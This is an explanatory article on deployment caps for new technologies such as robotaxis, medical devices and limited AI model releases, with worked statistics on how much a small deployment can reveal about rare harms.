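# Limits on how many units of a new technology may be deployed, and why companies resist them

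## What a deployment cap is and what it is for

In July 2026 the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), allowed Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, to run a commercial service with vehicles that have no steering wheel. Carrier Management (2026) reported that the permission covers up to 2,500 vehicles in each of the next two years. Zoox had 105 at the time.

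The 2,500 limit is a deployment cap, which restricts how many units of a product may be deployed, or how many people, customers or organisations it may reach, in a given period. Regulators use caps when tests before sale have settled some questions about a product's safety and only ordinary use can settle the rest. NHTSA (2026) granted Zoox an exemption, which is permission to sell or operate a product that does not meet an existing standard. The agency waived parts of eight equipment standards, including those on brakes, glazing and rear visibility, and found the vehicle at least as safe overall as one that meets them all. It had not yet settled how well the software drives. NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, told Reuters that the agency still wanted to make sure the driving system would "operate appropriately".

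### Caps, conditions and monitoring

A cap limits how many units of a product there may be, while a condition governs how the maker sells or runs the product, or obliges the maker to do something in return for permission. A maker that meets every condition can keep selling units until it reaches the cap. Zoox's permission includes conditions as well as a cap. NHTSA requires the company to keep its remote operators in the United States and to publish maps of where its vehicles run, and those duties would apply to a fleet of any size.

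Conditional approval lets a company sell a medicine on early evidence, provided it supplies more evidence later. The approval need not limit how many patients take the drug, so a great many may take it while the trial meant to confirm its value is still recruiting.

Post-market surveillance, the collection of safety data after a product is on general sale, does not restrict sales. A regulator can learn a great deal from it because so many people use the product, but it does not limit how many of them are harmed before anyone notices. Suppose a product seriously injures one user in 10,000, and the regulator needs a year to find out. If 5,000 people use it that year, the most likely number of injuries is zero. If two million do, it is about 200. Those 200 injuries are also the reason the regulator finds out, and this difficulty underlies most arguments about caps.

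The US humanitarian device exemption, for medical devices that treat rare conditions, is a borderline case of a deployment cap. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Humanitarian Device Exemption* gives the yearly limit as 8,000 times the number of devices one patient needs, so the limit is 16,000 for a treatment that takes two. A maker that exceeds the limit can keep selling the device but cannot profit from it for the rest of the year. The exemption therefore caps profitable sales but not the number of patients, although a device qualifies only if the condition it treats is rare.

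The other is the limited release of an AI model to a restricted set of users before, or instead of, general availability. This is a cap if the developer works from a closed list, but closer to a condition if anyone who passes vetting gets in. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) first limited a model unusually good at finding software flaws to a list of launch partners and a little over 40 other organisations. By November 2026, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, organisations could apply for access to a successor through verification programmes, and the company gave no fixed number.

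| Instrument | What the rule counts | Limit | Who may raise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle exemption (US) | Vehicles sold in any 12 months | 2,500 | Congress |
| Conditional drug approval | Nothing; the maker owes more evidence | None required | Usually no limit to raise |
| Humanitarian device exemption (US) | Devices sold at a profit in a year | 8,000 times the devices one patient needs | Congress |
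| Post-market surveillance | Harms, after general sale | None | No limit to raise |
| Limited AI release | Organisations with access | Varies; often unpublished | The developer, at times with government consent |

### The six elements

A complete deployment cap specifies six things: the unit counted, the number allowed, the duration, the duty to report, the rule for raising the limit and the rule for revoking the permission.

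The unit a cap counts matters because harm comes from use. Exposure is the amount of use in which a harm could occur, such as miles driven, patients treated or conversations held. Rules tend to count something easier to track. A bill before the council of Washington, D.C., in November 2026 would have allowed each robotaxi operator 200 vehicles, and 800 in the whole city. Rogers (2026), in *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers’ Right to Organize*, estimated that charging, cleaning and repairs would keep perhaps a third or more of a fleet out of service at any time, which would leave about 130 of the 200 on the road. Each of those 130 might drive far more in a day than a private car does. Counting organisations measures exposure even less precisely, because one company may try an AI model on a single program while another runs it on all the software it has ever released.

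It also matters whether a cap counts the whole fleet or only additions to it. The D.C. limit applied to the whole fleet, while the federal limit applies to additions, which the U.S. Code caps at 2,500 vehicles sold in any 12-month period. An exemption of this type lasts at most two years, but the maker may apply to renew it, and under NHTSA's *Interim Part 555 Guidance and Enhanced Application Instructions* its terms apply to each vehicle for the vehicle's whole life. If no vehicles are scrapped, a maker that sells the maximum every year could have 5,000 on the road after two years and, with one renewal, 10,000 after four years, which is four times the annual limit.

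Congress set the same limit of 2,500 for low-emission vehicles, cars with new safety features and cars that drive themselves, so the number can hardly reflect a calculation about the risks of any one of them. A neighbouring provision lets small manufacturers build up to 325 replica cars a year.

That replica provision also requires little reporting. Each manufacturer reports annually how many cars it built, describes them and lists the standards they do not meet, but need not report how the cars fared on the road. Zoox must report crashes and inappropriate stops, and NHTSA can adjust the company's terms in response. The D.C. bill would have required operators to report within 12 hours any crash that involved injury, death or more than $1,000 in damage.

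Caps differ most in who may raise them and on what grounds. NHTSA cannot raise the 2,500-vehicle limit, because Congress set it, but it can loosen almost all the other terms. If a maker asks for new operating locations or new vehicle capabilities, NHTSA can grant them by updating an "operational authorization" without reopening the exemption. Exposure can therefore grow even if the number of vehicles does not. The first version of the D.C. bill let the city's transport department raise the cap once it had approved an operator's plan for expansion. The November version removed that power, so any increase would have needed a new law. *Legislation to bring autonomous vehicles to DC fails* (Bash, 2026) reported that a council committee voted the bill down days later, on 12 November.

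In the device programme, too, the legislature raised the limit. In 2016 Congress doubled the patient threshold from fewer than 4,000 people a year to no more than 8,000, according to FDA's *Humanitarian Use Device (HUD) Designation Program*. For AI models, there may be no written rule for raising a limit. When Anthropic wanted to give its Mythos model to about 70 more companies, beyond the roughly 50 organisations that already had it, the White House refused, partly out of concern that more users would leave less computing capacity for the government, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits*. Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint", according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). Neither side cited a threshold agreed beforehand.

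Revocation is the last element. NHTSA may end or modify an exemption that no longer serves the public interest or that a maker obtained with false information, and any interested person may petition it to do so. This power is broad, but no specific trigger, such as a set number of crashes, requires the agency to use it. The D.C. bill provided a faster remedy, an order to stop operations immediately if an operator posed an imminent threat to public safety.

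### Four purposes, and how they conflict

The simplest purpose of a cap is to limit total harm. If each unit can do only a limited amount of damage, fewer units can do less in total, even if nobody collects any data. By this reasoning, a lower cap is always safer.

A second purpose is to produce safety information, and a lower cap can serve that purpose less well. Congress wrote "field evaluation" into two of the four grounds for a vehicle exemption. Zoox received its exemption on another ground, that its vehicle is at least as safe overall as a compliant one. But NHTSA's press release, *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*, still describes the programme as existing "primarily to test new technologies".

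Caps can also give other people time to prepare. Anthropic expected that less careful people would soon have models with similar hacking ability, so it gave defenders early access to let them fix their software first. In such a case, the length of the head start and who gets it matter more than the exact number of participants. Workers may need time just as much. The D.C. bill set aside part of its fees to retrain displaced rideshare drivers, and a small fleet would have displaced them more slowly.

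The fourth purpose is to keep the decision reversible. A regulator can withdraw a few hundred vehicles more easily than a few million, before cities, customers and investors have adapted to the product. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) models this formally. In the model, development is irreversible, and a developer and a regulator start with the same belief about whether a technology is beneficial. The developer then privately learns more as it develops the technology, and at any given level of confidence it wants to go further than the regulator does. The regulator does not know what the developer will learn or how quickly, so it looks for the rule that performs best in the worst case.

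Judged by worst-case outcomes, the best rule in Koh and Sanguanmoo's model is a fixed fee and a hard quota, with no extra charge for development below the quota. Below the quota, the developer can respond freely to bad news, and any news bad enough to make it stop would also make the more cautious regulator want to stop. The quota guards against what Koh and Sanguanmoo call weak optimism, where nothing terrible has happened yet, so the developer becomes just confident enough to continue, though a regulator with the same belief would not. This can go on for a long time when harms are rare and extreme, and the model puts no bound on the regulator's loss without a quota. The quota may change, but only as the regulator learns. A regulator who cared about average outcomes might choose a different rule, but the result still shows why a developer's growing confidence is a poor reason to lift a limit.

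One number will rarely serve all four purposes. A fleet small enough to make a death unlikely will also produce little evidence about how often deaths occur. Releasing a model only to the most skilled security teams gives defenders time to prepare but reveals little about what the general public would do with it. People who are preparing need a cap to stay fixed for a known period, whereas a cap meant to gather information should change as the data come in. The revised D.C. bill would have limited harm reasonably well, but no agency could have allowed a larger fleet in response to a good safety record, which removes much of the reason to gather one. Even a small deployment can be hard to reverse. Surgical implants, for example, are difficult to recall however few patients have received them.

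### Exposure, event rate, baseline and power

How much the first two purposes conflict depends on how common the harm is. Three statistical terms make this easier to discuss. Suppose a baker who has always found about one bad egg in 200 changes supplier. The exposure is the number of new eggs cracked. The event rate is the number of harms per unit of exposure, here bad eggs per egg cracked. The baseline is the event rate of whatever the new thing replaces, here the old supplier's one in 200.

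The baker cracks 50 of the new eggs and all of them are good. This is only weak evidence that the new eggs are as good as the old ones. A batch of 50 old eggs would have no bad ones nearly four times in five, and if the new eggs were twice as likely to be bad, a batch of 50 would still have none about six times in ten. In 5,000 of those new eggs, the baker should expect around 50 bad ones, compared with 25 from the old supplier, and that difference is hard to miss.

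Statistical power is the probability that a deployment of a given size detects a difference or harm of a given size, if it exists. The power to detect a doubling in the rate of bad eggs is low with 50 eggs and close to 1 with 5,000. Power also depends on the size of the difference, so 5,000 eggs would probably be too few to detect a supplier whose rate was only a tenth higher.

The baker's two easy steps, counting the eggs and remembering the old supplier, are both difficult with robotaxis. Zoox takes its baseline from public US crash and fatality data and adjusts them for the roads and conditions where its vehicles operate, according to Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026). Some adjustment is necessary because a service confined to parts of Las Vegas and San Francisco does not face the national mix of roads, but a different adjustment would give a different standard to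 beat. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body, complained that most companies do not report how many miles their autonomous vehicles drive, according to PBS's *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels*. Without the mileage, nobody outside a company can work out its crash rate, whatever the size of its fleet.

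## How much a small deployment can show about a rare harm

If a regulator knows how far a fleet will drive, it can work out in advance how much it could learn from the fleet. The expected number of harms is rn, where r is the event rate and n is the exposure, such as miles driven or number of users. If a product harms one user in 10,000 and 3,000 people use it, rn is 0.3. The actual number of harms will be a whole number, so the regulator needs to know the probability of none, one or several.

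### The Poisson model

The usual tool is the Poisson model, which assumes that harms occur independently of one another and at a constant rate. Imagine dividing the exposure into k tiny slices, each with a probability rn/k of containing a harm. The chance that all k slices are free of harm is (1 − rn/k)^k. As the slices get smaller, this approaches exp(−rn), which means the number e (about 2.718) raised to the power −rn. The chance of at least one harm is whatever remains:

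P(at least one harm) = 1 − exp(−rn)

When rn is small, the chance of seeing at least one harm is close to rn. For example, an rn of 0.1 gives a 9.5% chance. When rn is 1, the chance is 63%, so a deployment large enough to cause one harm on average will still cause none more than a third of the time. A 95% chance requires an rn of about 3.

Real harms break both assumptions to some degree. One crash can hurt several people, so injuries come in clusters and it is better to count crashes. NHTSA's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026) gives about 2.42 million people injured but only 1.68 million injury crashes. Shared software is a harder problem. In July 2026 Zoox updated all 105 of its vehicles to fix a flaw in how they detect smoke, according to Ubergizmo's *Amazon’s Zoox Recalls Entire Robotaxi Fleet to Fix Smoke Detection Flaw* (2026). When every vehicle runs the same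 software, one large fire could in principle cause errors in several of them on the same afternoon.

An update like that one also changes the event rate. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* that a constant rate suits an unchanging vehicle in unchanging conditions. They added that if a test vehicle killed someone, the redesign that followed could make the earlier data obsolete. They still used a constant rate as a first approximation, partly because it is simple enough to show where the difficulty lies.

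### The rule of three

If the deployment ends and nobody has been harmed, the true rate of harm may be zero, or it may be low enough that the users escaped harm by chance. A very high rate is implausible, because it would almost certainly have produced a harm. The conventional cut-off, the 95% upper bound, is the rate r at which a harm-free run would have had only a 5% chance of happening. Setting exp(−rn) equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives rn = ln 20 ≈ 2.996, so r is very nearly 3/n.

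If a technology is used n times without harm, the rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on the rate of harm at about 3/n, so 300 uses without harm give a bound of 1 in 100. For very small groups, the exact formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), is more accurate. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* derives it for early trials of new treatments. With ten patients, the exact formula gives 26%, while the rule of three gives 30%. By 30 patients, the two differ by less than half a percentage point.

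According to Zhao and colleagues, 95% confidence in a bound means that if the true failure rate were higher than the bound, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5%. People often misread it as a 95% chance that the true rate is below the bound. That claim would depend on an estimate of the product's safety from before anybody used it, and methods that use such prior evidence can require either more exposure or less.

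A bound is also a poor estimate of the rate. Drug regulators advise companies to use 3/n when they assign a frequency to a side effect that never appeared in trials and was found only after the drug went on sale. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that this makes some side effects look more common than they are.

### A fleet of 2,500 and a fleet of 105

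The vehicle exemption allows 2,500 vehicles a year. If all of them are on the road from the first day and each drives 50,000 miles that year, they cover 125 million miles in total. If nobody dies, the upper bound on the death rate is 3 divided by 125 million, or 2.4 deaths per 100 million miles.

The human rate is less than half of that, at 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles in 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* (2026). NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* gives a lower estimate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026, but the rate for the first half of 2025 was also below the full-year rate, so 1.10 is the safer figure to use. Even if the largest fleet one year's exemption allows went a full year without a death, the vehicles could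 therefore still be twice as deadly as human drivers.

A year without deaths would not be surprising. At human drivers' death rate, 125 million miles a year would result in 1.4 deaths on average, with no deaths in about one year in four. A fleet with twice that death rate would have no deaths in about 6% of years.

A single death would be just as inconclusive. The best estimate would then be 0.8 deaths per 100 million miles, which is lower than the rate for human drivers, but the upper bound would rise to 3.8. (With one event, the 3 in the rule of three becomes 4.74.) A regulator would need to see at least five deaths in the year to conclude, at the usual 5% significance level, that the fleet was worse than human drivers. A fleet twice as deadly as human drivers would have only about a 14% chance of causing five or more.

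Zoox's actual fleet of 105 would cover 5.25 million miles on the same assumption. With no deaths, the upper bound is 57 per 100 million miles, about 52 times the human rate. Even if those vehicles were ten times as deadly as human drivers, they would more likely than not get through the year without killing anyone. At that death rate, the 2,500 vehicles would cause about 14 deaths, which would make the problem obvious. A year of data from the larger fleet could therefore rule out a failure on that scale, but would not be enough to distinguish a good driver from a mediocre one.

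The strength of the evidence can depend as much on how quickly a company builds its vehicles as on how many the rule allows. Zoox may add another 2,500 vehicles in its second year. If each batch arrived on the first day of its year, the fleet would drive 375 million miles over the two years, and a clean record would lower the bound to 0.8, below the human rate. If deliveries were steady through both years, the fleet would drive 250 million miles and the bound would be 1.2, just above the human rate.

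A fleet has to drive about 272 million miles without a death to bring the upper bound on its death rate down to the human rate of 1.10 per 100 million miles. That would take either luck or a very safe vehicle. Human drivers would cause about three deaths over that distance. A fleet 20% safer than human drivers would cause 2.4 on average and have a clean record only 9% of the time, so it would usually fail the test despite being safer. A fleet ten times as safe as human drivers would pass about three times in four.

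### Showing an improvement

A test that a modestly safer fleet is likely to pass must allow for some deaths and requires far more exposure. The amount depends on the significance level and power chosen for the test. The significance level, here 1 in 20, is the maximum chance that a fleet no safer than human drivers would pass by luck. The power, here 4 in 5, is the chance that a fleet 20% safer than human drivers would pass.

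Let E be the number of harms that human drivers would cause over the same distance. In the Poisson model the variance of a count equals its mean, so the standard deviation is the mean's square root. If the new fleet is no better than human drivers, its count will centre on E with a standard deviation of √E, and it will fall below E − 1.645√E only 5% of the time. That is the pass mark. If the fleet is 20% safer, its count will centre on 0.8E with a standard deviation of √(0.8E), and four times in five it will come in below 0.8E + 0.842√(0.8E). The exposure is just large enough when these two values meet:

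E − 1.645√E = 0.8E + 0.842√(0.8E)

0.2E = 2.398√E

√E = 11.99, so E ≈ 144

The fleet must therefore drive the distance over which human drivers would cause 144 harms, and it passes if it causes 124 or fewer. A fleet that is 20% safer than human drivers would cause about 115, so if the harm is death, about that many people would die during a successful test.

The figure of 144 is the same for any harm, but the number of miles it corresponds to depends on how common the harm is. At 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, 144 deaths correspond to about 13 billion miles, which 2,500 vehicles would take 105 years to drive. Injury crashes are much more common, at about 51 per 100 million miles based on NHTSA's figures for 2024, so 144 of them correspond to 283 million miles. The same vehicles would drive that in a little over two years.

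The answer also depends heavily on the size of the improvement. The table repeats the calculation for other sizes, with the same significance, power and 125 million miles a year.

| True reduction in the event rate | Expected baseline events needed | Miles, counting deaths | Time for 2,500 vehicles | Miles, counting injury crashes | Time for 2,500 vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 597 | 54 billion | 434 years | 1.2 billion | 9 years |
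| 20% | 144 | 13 billion | 105 years | 283 million | 2.3 years |
| 50% | 20 | 1.8 billion | 15 years | 39 million | 4 months |
| 80% | 6 | 580 million | 5 years | 13 million | 5 weeks |

Detecting an improvement half as large takes roughly four times the exposure. A fleet of 2,500 vehicles could show a very large improvement in injury crashes within weeks, but would need longer than a human lifetime to show a modest improvement in deaths. The smaller fleet of 105 vehicles, if it crashed at the human rate, would average 2.7 injury crashes a year and have about a 7% chance of having none, so even a year without an injury crash would narrowly miss the 5% standard for showing an improvement.

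These conversions somewhat overstate the miles needed, because the national figures count a collision between two vehicles as one crash. A fleet operator counts every crash that involves one of its vehicles, so its rate should be compared with the number of human-driven vehicles that crash per mile, which is higher. If the average injury crash involved 1.8 vehicles, the 283 million miles would fall to about 157 million. After a similar correction for deaths, the 2,500 vehicles would still need more than 50 years of driving.

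A regulator could instead use a non-inferiority test, which might require only evidence that the fleet is no more than 50% deadlier than human drivers. A fleet that was actually 20% safer would then need to drive about 1.4 billion miles to have the same 80% chance of passing. That would take 2,500 vehicles 11 years, which is still too long to be much use, and the public might not accept the standard.

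### The RAND study

The best-known calculation of this kind is in Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the American research institute RAND. Developers of driverless cars had presented test-driving data to Congress, and Kalra and Paddock asked how far the cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. Google's test fleet then had 55 vehicles. It had covered about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode since 2009, with 11 crashes and no deaths.

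"Driving to Safety" calculates how many miles self-driving cars would have to drive to support three different claims about their safety. It starts from the 2013 rates for human drivers (1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles). To convert the mileage into time, it assumes a fleet of 100 vehicles driving day and night, all year, at an average of 25 miles per hour.

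| Claim to demonstrate | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, after no events at all | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
| Rate 20% better than the human one, with 80% power | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

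The 275 million miles comes from the rule of three again, with a slightly different human rate. Estimating a rate to within 20% takes about 96 events, since (1.96/0.2)² is 96. Safer vehicles must drive further to produce that many events, which makes their safety harder to measure. Showing a 5% improvement in deaths would take 215 billion miles, which Kalra and Paddock called "almost ludicrous".

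Their figure of 11 billion miles corresponds to about 124 expected baseline deaths, compared with 144 in the calculation above. The figures differ because their formula uses the smaller spread in the death count of a fleet that is already 20% safer, even when it calculates how often an unimproved fleet would pass by luck. With 124 expected deaths, an unimproved fleet would pass about 7% of the time, rather than the intended 5%. The discrepancy doesn't matter in practice, because the test would take 500 to 600 years either way.

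The study's larger simplification was to treat the human rate as known and fixed. Kalra and Paddock acknowledged this, and noted that the rate had fallen from 1.73 in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. NHTSA put it at 1.26 in 2023, and by 2025 it had fallen 13%, to 1.10. That two-year drop is more than half of the improvement that the 13-billion-mile test is meant to detect, and no one can keep the baseline fixed during a test that lasts a century. If the regulator has to measure the baseline at the same time, by following a comparison group of equal size, each group needs enough exposure to produce about 280 expected events at the baseline rate, which almost quadruples the total exposure.

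RAND's most outdated assumption is the size of the fleet. Waymo, the robotaxi company that grew out of Google's project, passed 200 million miles with no human driver in February 2026, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). That is more than RAND's requirement for injuries but a small fraction of its requirement for deaths. So Kalra and Paddock's conclusion that developers could not "drive their way to safety" still holds for a modest improvement in deaths, but no longer for injuries. They also concluded that pilot studies might be an essential step before widespread use, which supports something like a cap.

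Their hypothetical vehicles each drove 219,000 miles a year, more than four times the 50,000 assumed above. At that rate, 2,500 vehicles would drive 13 billion miles in 24 years instead of 105 under the same cap.

### Medicines and AI models

The same arithmetic applies to drug trials. Suppose 3,000 people take a new medicine before its approval, and it causes liver failure in 1 in 10,000 patients. The expected number of cases is 0.3, and the chance of seeing at least one is 1 − exp(−0.3), or 26%. If the trials find no cases, as they would about three times in four, the 95% upper bound on the rate will be 1 in 1,000, ten times the true rate. The trials would need 30,000 patients to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case.

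One case may not be enough to raise the alarm, either, because livers fail for other reasons and doctors may put it down to bad luck. The rule of three works best for harms that almost never happen without the product. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a study of an inhaled painkiller. If none of 1,250 patients had liver problems, the rule would put the rate below 2.4 per 1,000. But the researchers expected about 16 of the patients to have liver problems anyway, so they added a comparison group of similar size and drew on a further 10,000 patients from another period. When a harm has a background rate, finding it means comparing two rates, which takes sample sizes closer to those in the section on improvement than to those the rule of three suggests.

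AI models accumulate exposure much faster, but their developers may care about much rarer failures. Suppose a model does something dangerous in 1 of every 10 million conversations. A limited release of a million conversations would have about a 10% chance of producing a failure. If none occurred, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be 3 per million, which is 30 times the true rate. A general release with 100 million conversations a day would then produce about ten failures daily. Reviewers might also fail to recognise some failures. If they caught only half, the limited release would have about a 5% chance of revealing the problem.

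### Frequent events as proxies for rare ones

Since severe harms are too rare to count, regulators and developers often count something milder and more common, on the theory that the two go together. Shortly after the RAND study appeared, Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a post to a mailing list on system safety, suggested counting crashes instead of deaths. Seat belts and airbags stop most crashes from killing anyone, Bishop argued, and they "won't go away if cars become driverless". Reading from RAND's graph, Bishop put the requirement at about a million miles, which 100 cars could drive in a year at 10,000 miles each. (RAND's own table gives 1.6 million, and both figures assume no crashes at all.)

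The argument amounts to splitting the death rate in two:

deaths per mile = crashes per mile × deaths per crash

A small fleet is enough to measure the crash rate, but the number of deaths per crash has to be estimated from human driving. According to NHTSA's figures for 2024, about one police-reported crash in 170 is fatal. If that ratio carries over to the new vehicles, a 20% fall in crashes means a 20% fall in deaths. But if crashes fall by half and each remaining crash is twice as likely to kill, the number of deaths stays the same.

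The ratio of deaths to crashes could rise or fall. A vehicle that avoids minor scrapes in car parks but drives no better at speed would have far fewer crashes and just as many deaths. A vehicle that brakes earlier might have the same number of crashes but at lower speeds, and so fewer deaths. Bishop's reasoning concerns people inside the car. A robotaxi's seat belts don't protect people outside it, and pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists and others outside cars and trucks made up 38% of those killed on US roads in 2024.

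Some evidence suggests that Waymo's vehicles have a lower ratio of injury crashes to police-reported crashes than human drivers do. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises a comparison of Waymo's driving with human benchmarks over 7.1 million miles, which found 80% fewer vehicles in crashes with a reported injury but only 55% fewer in crashes reported to the police. Police-reported crashes alone would have understated the improvement in injuries. A later comparison found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. The remaining crashes are therefore a different mix from those of human drivers, and their ratio of deaths to crashes may differ too. The larger improvement in the more serious outcome is encouraging, but going from injuries to deaths is still an extrapolation.

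Both sides of the comparison must also count the proxy in the same way, which gets harder as the event gets milder. Everyone records deaths, but many drivers who dent a bumper tell nobody. Kalra and Paddock put the human crash rate at 190 per 100 million miles for reported crashes alone and 382 with an allowance for unreported ones. A robotaxi company that recorded every crash and had 300 per 100 million miles would look much worse than human drivers on the first figure and clearly better on the second. Injury crashes are a reasonable compromise, since they are common enough to measure with a fleet of 2,500 and serious enough that people report most of them.

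A proxy can also fail because companies learn to improve it directly. For years developers published how often a human test driver had to take over from the software. Zhao and colleagues warned that treating these takeovers, or disengagements, as a measure of safety was misleading and could lead companies to improve the number instead of safety. A driver told to intervene less will produce a better figure immediately. And as the software improves, the driver may come to trust it, pay less attention, and fail to take over when needed. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a longer version of the work, Zhao, Salako and colleagues argued that the trend in disengagements is useful for planning tests but unsuitable as a basis for safety claims.

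AI developers can use a finer-grained proxy, the probability that a model gives a particular answer to a question. They can estimate it by asking the same question thousands of times, or calculate it directly. A question that produces a dangerous answer once in 100,000 attempts will probably look harmless when a user asks it once, but the developer can still measure that probability. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) uses such probabilities to predict risk in larger deployments. The more questions users ask, the riskier the worst of them is likely to be, so the study extrapolates from how risk is distributed among the riskiest questions in a small test set. It tested forecasts for deployments up to 1,000 times the size of the test set. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) used a similar approach on 7,725 questions, making forecasts from 30%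 of them and treating the rest as the deployment. It found the forecasts reliable, but this was an easy test because the simulated deployment was little more than twice the size of the sample.

With this method, developers could learn something from a million conversations about a failure that has not happened yet, which they cannot do by counting failures. The method works only if failures come from ordinary variation in the model's answers and later questions resemble earlier ones. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* did not test what happens when the questions change. It suggests drawing test questions from past use or small beta tests. In that case, a limited release would be worth running for the questions it collects, even if nothing goes wrong.

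## Raising a limit in stages and combining evidence

The calculations so far assume that there is no evidence about a fleet before its first mile, and that the regulator judges its record only once, at the end. In practice, simulations, track tests and design reviews provide evidence before deployment, and a regulator can review the record as it grows and raise the cap in stages. Using the earlier evidence and reviewing the record in stages can both greatly reduce the exposure needed for a decision, but they require assumptions that the simple calculations don't.

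### Starting from what is already known

Bayesian inference is the standard way to combine earlier knowledge with new data. An assessor states how probable each possible event rate seemed before deployment (the prior), then updates those probabilities as the fleet drives. Few assessors could defend a probability for every possible death rate, and when the fleet has had no deaths, the data do little to correct a badly chosen prior.

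In conservative Bayesian inference, which Zhao and colleagues extended to driverless vehicles, the assessor has to specify only the parts of the prior they can defend. Many complete priors will fit those parts, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable result.

In their example, a company aims to build a vehicle 100 times safer than human drivers, which means about 1.09 deaths per 10 billion miles. Before any road testing, the assessor is 90% confident that the company has succeeded. The assessor accepts that no vehicle can do better than one death in 10^15 miles, because tyres and engines sometimes fail, but has no view on how the remaining 10% of probability is distributed.

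The next step is to find the worst prior that fits those beliefs. The claim is that the vehicle is at least as safe as human drivers, whose rate is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. As long as the fleet has had no deaths, the worst prior puts the 90% exactly at the company's goal and the other 10% just above the human rate. The 10% goes there because, of all the vehicles that would make the claim false, one slightly worse than human drivers is the most likely to drive a long way without a death.

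The last step is the update. Let g be the death rate at the company's goal, h the human rate and n the number of miles driven without a death. A vehicle with rate g has a clean record with probability exp(−gn), and one with rate h with probability exp(−hn), so:

P(at least as safe as human drivers) = 0.9 exp(−gn) / [0.9 exp(−gn) + 0.1 exp(−hn)]

This reaches 95% at 69 million miles, while the rule of three requires 275 million. A fleet of 2,500 vehicles, each driving 50,000 miles a year, would need under seven months to cover the first distance and more than two years to cover the second.

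All of that saving comes from the prior. If the assessor starts 10% confident that the company met its goal, the requirement rises to 476 million miles. At 50%, the formula gives about 273 million, almost the same as the rule of three gives. At 95%, it gives zero, because the assessor already has the confidence that the driving was supposed to provide.

A death also raises the required mileage far more than it does in the simple calculation. With one death, the rule of three's requirement rises to about 435 million miles, while the formula of Zhao and colleagues, with the same 90% confidence, requires about 1.6 billion. The worst prior changes after a death. Under the new one, a vehicle that met the goal would be almost perfect, so a death is strong evidence that this vehicle did not meet it.

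The 90% confidence is therefore the number to challenge. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on how many earlier systems that passed similar checks later proved safe. No such record exists for driverless vehicles at this level of safety, because confirming a death rate one-hundredth of the human rate would take about 27 billion miles without a death. The confidence has to come from other sources, such as simulation or a simple backup system that engineers can verify thoroughly.

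Simulations have the same shortage of crashes, which testers can ease with importance sampling, making dangerous situations more common than on real roads and then giving each resulting crash less weight. If sudden cut-ins are 1,000 times as common in the simulation, a crash caused by one counts as a thousandth of a crash. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* that independent testers use this method to estimate crash rates before large-scale deployment, alongside something like a driving test. The estimate's accuracy depends on how realistic the simulated traffic is. A regulator could check this by simulating ordinary human driving in the same simulator and comparing the crash rate with the real one.

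Software updates weaken the prior too. Suppose the first version of a vehicle drove 69 million miles without a death, and the assessor is 99% sure that the next version is no worse. Zhao and colleagues calculate that the new version needs to drive around 19 million miles without a death. If the assessor is only 80% sure, the new version needs around 170 million. That is more than the first version needed, because the assessor's strong initial confidence applied only to that version. The same figures apply when an unchanged vehicle moves to a new city.

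*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) relaxes another assumption, that the results of test runs are independent of each other. If they may be related, more clean runs can eventually reduce confidence in a bound on the failure rate. This cannot happen if the assessor gives some probability to the system having no faults.

### Letting each clean stage justify the next

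Believing that a system may have no faults also makes it possible to plan its deployment in stages. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) calculate how likely a system is to get through the next stage without a mishap. This takes far less evidence than showing that the system meets a target mishap rate.

Suppose an assessor is 92% sure that a vehicle's driving software has no fault that could cause a mishap, and the vehicle completes a first stage without one. The company wants a second stage five times as long. Under the paper's formula, the worst case is a fault with a 31% chance of causing a mishap in the first stage and an 84% chance in the second. A fault more likely to cause mishaps would probably have caused one already, and a fault less likely to cause them would be less of a risk in the second stage. After the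 clean first stage, the probability that the worst-case fault exists falls from 8% to 5.7%. The risk of a mishap in the second stage is 84% of that, or just under 5%.

The same reasoning applies after the second stage, with all the miles driven up to that point as the new base. A million clean miles would justify 5 million more, then 30 million, then 180 million, for a total of 216 million after three increases.

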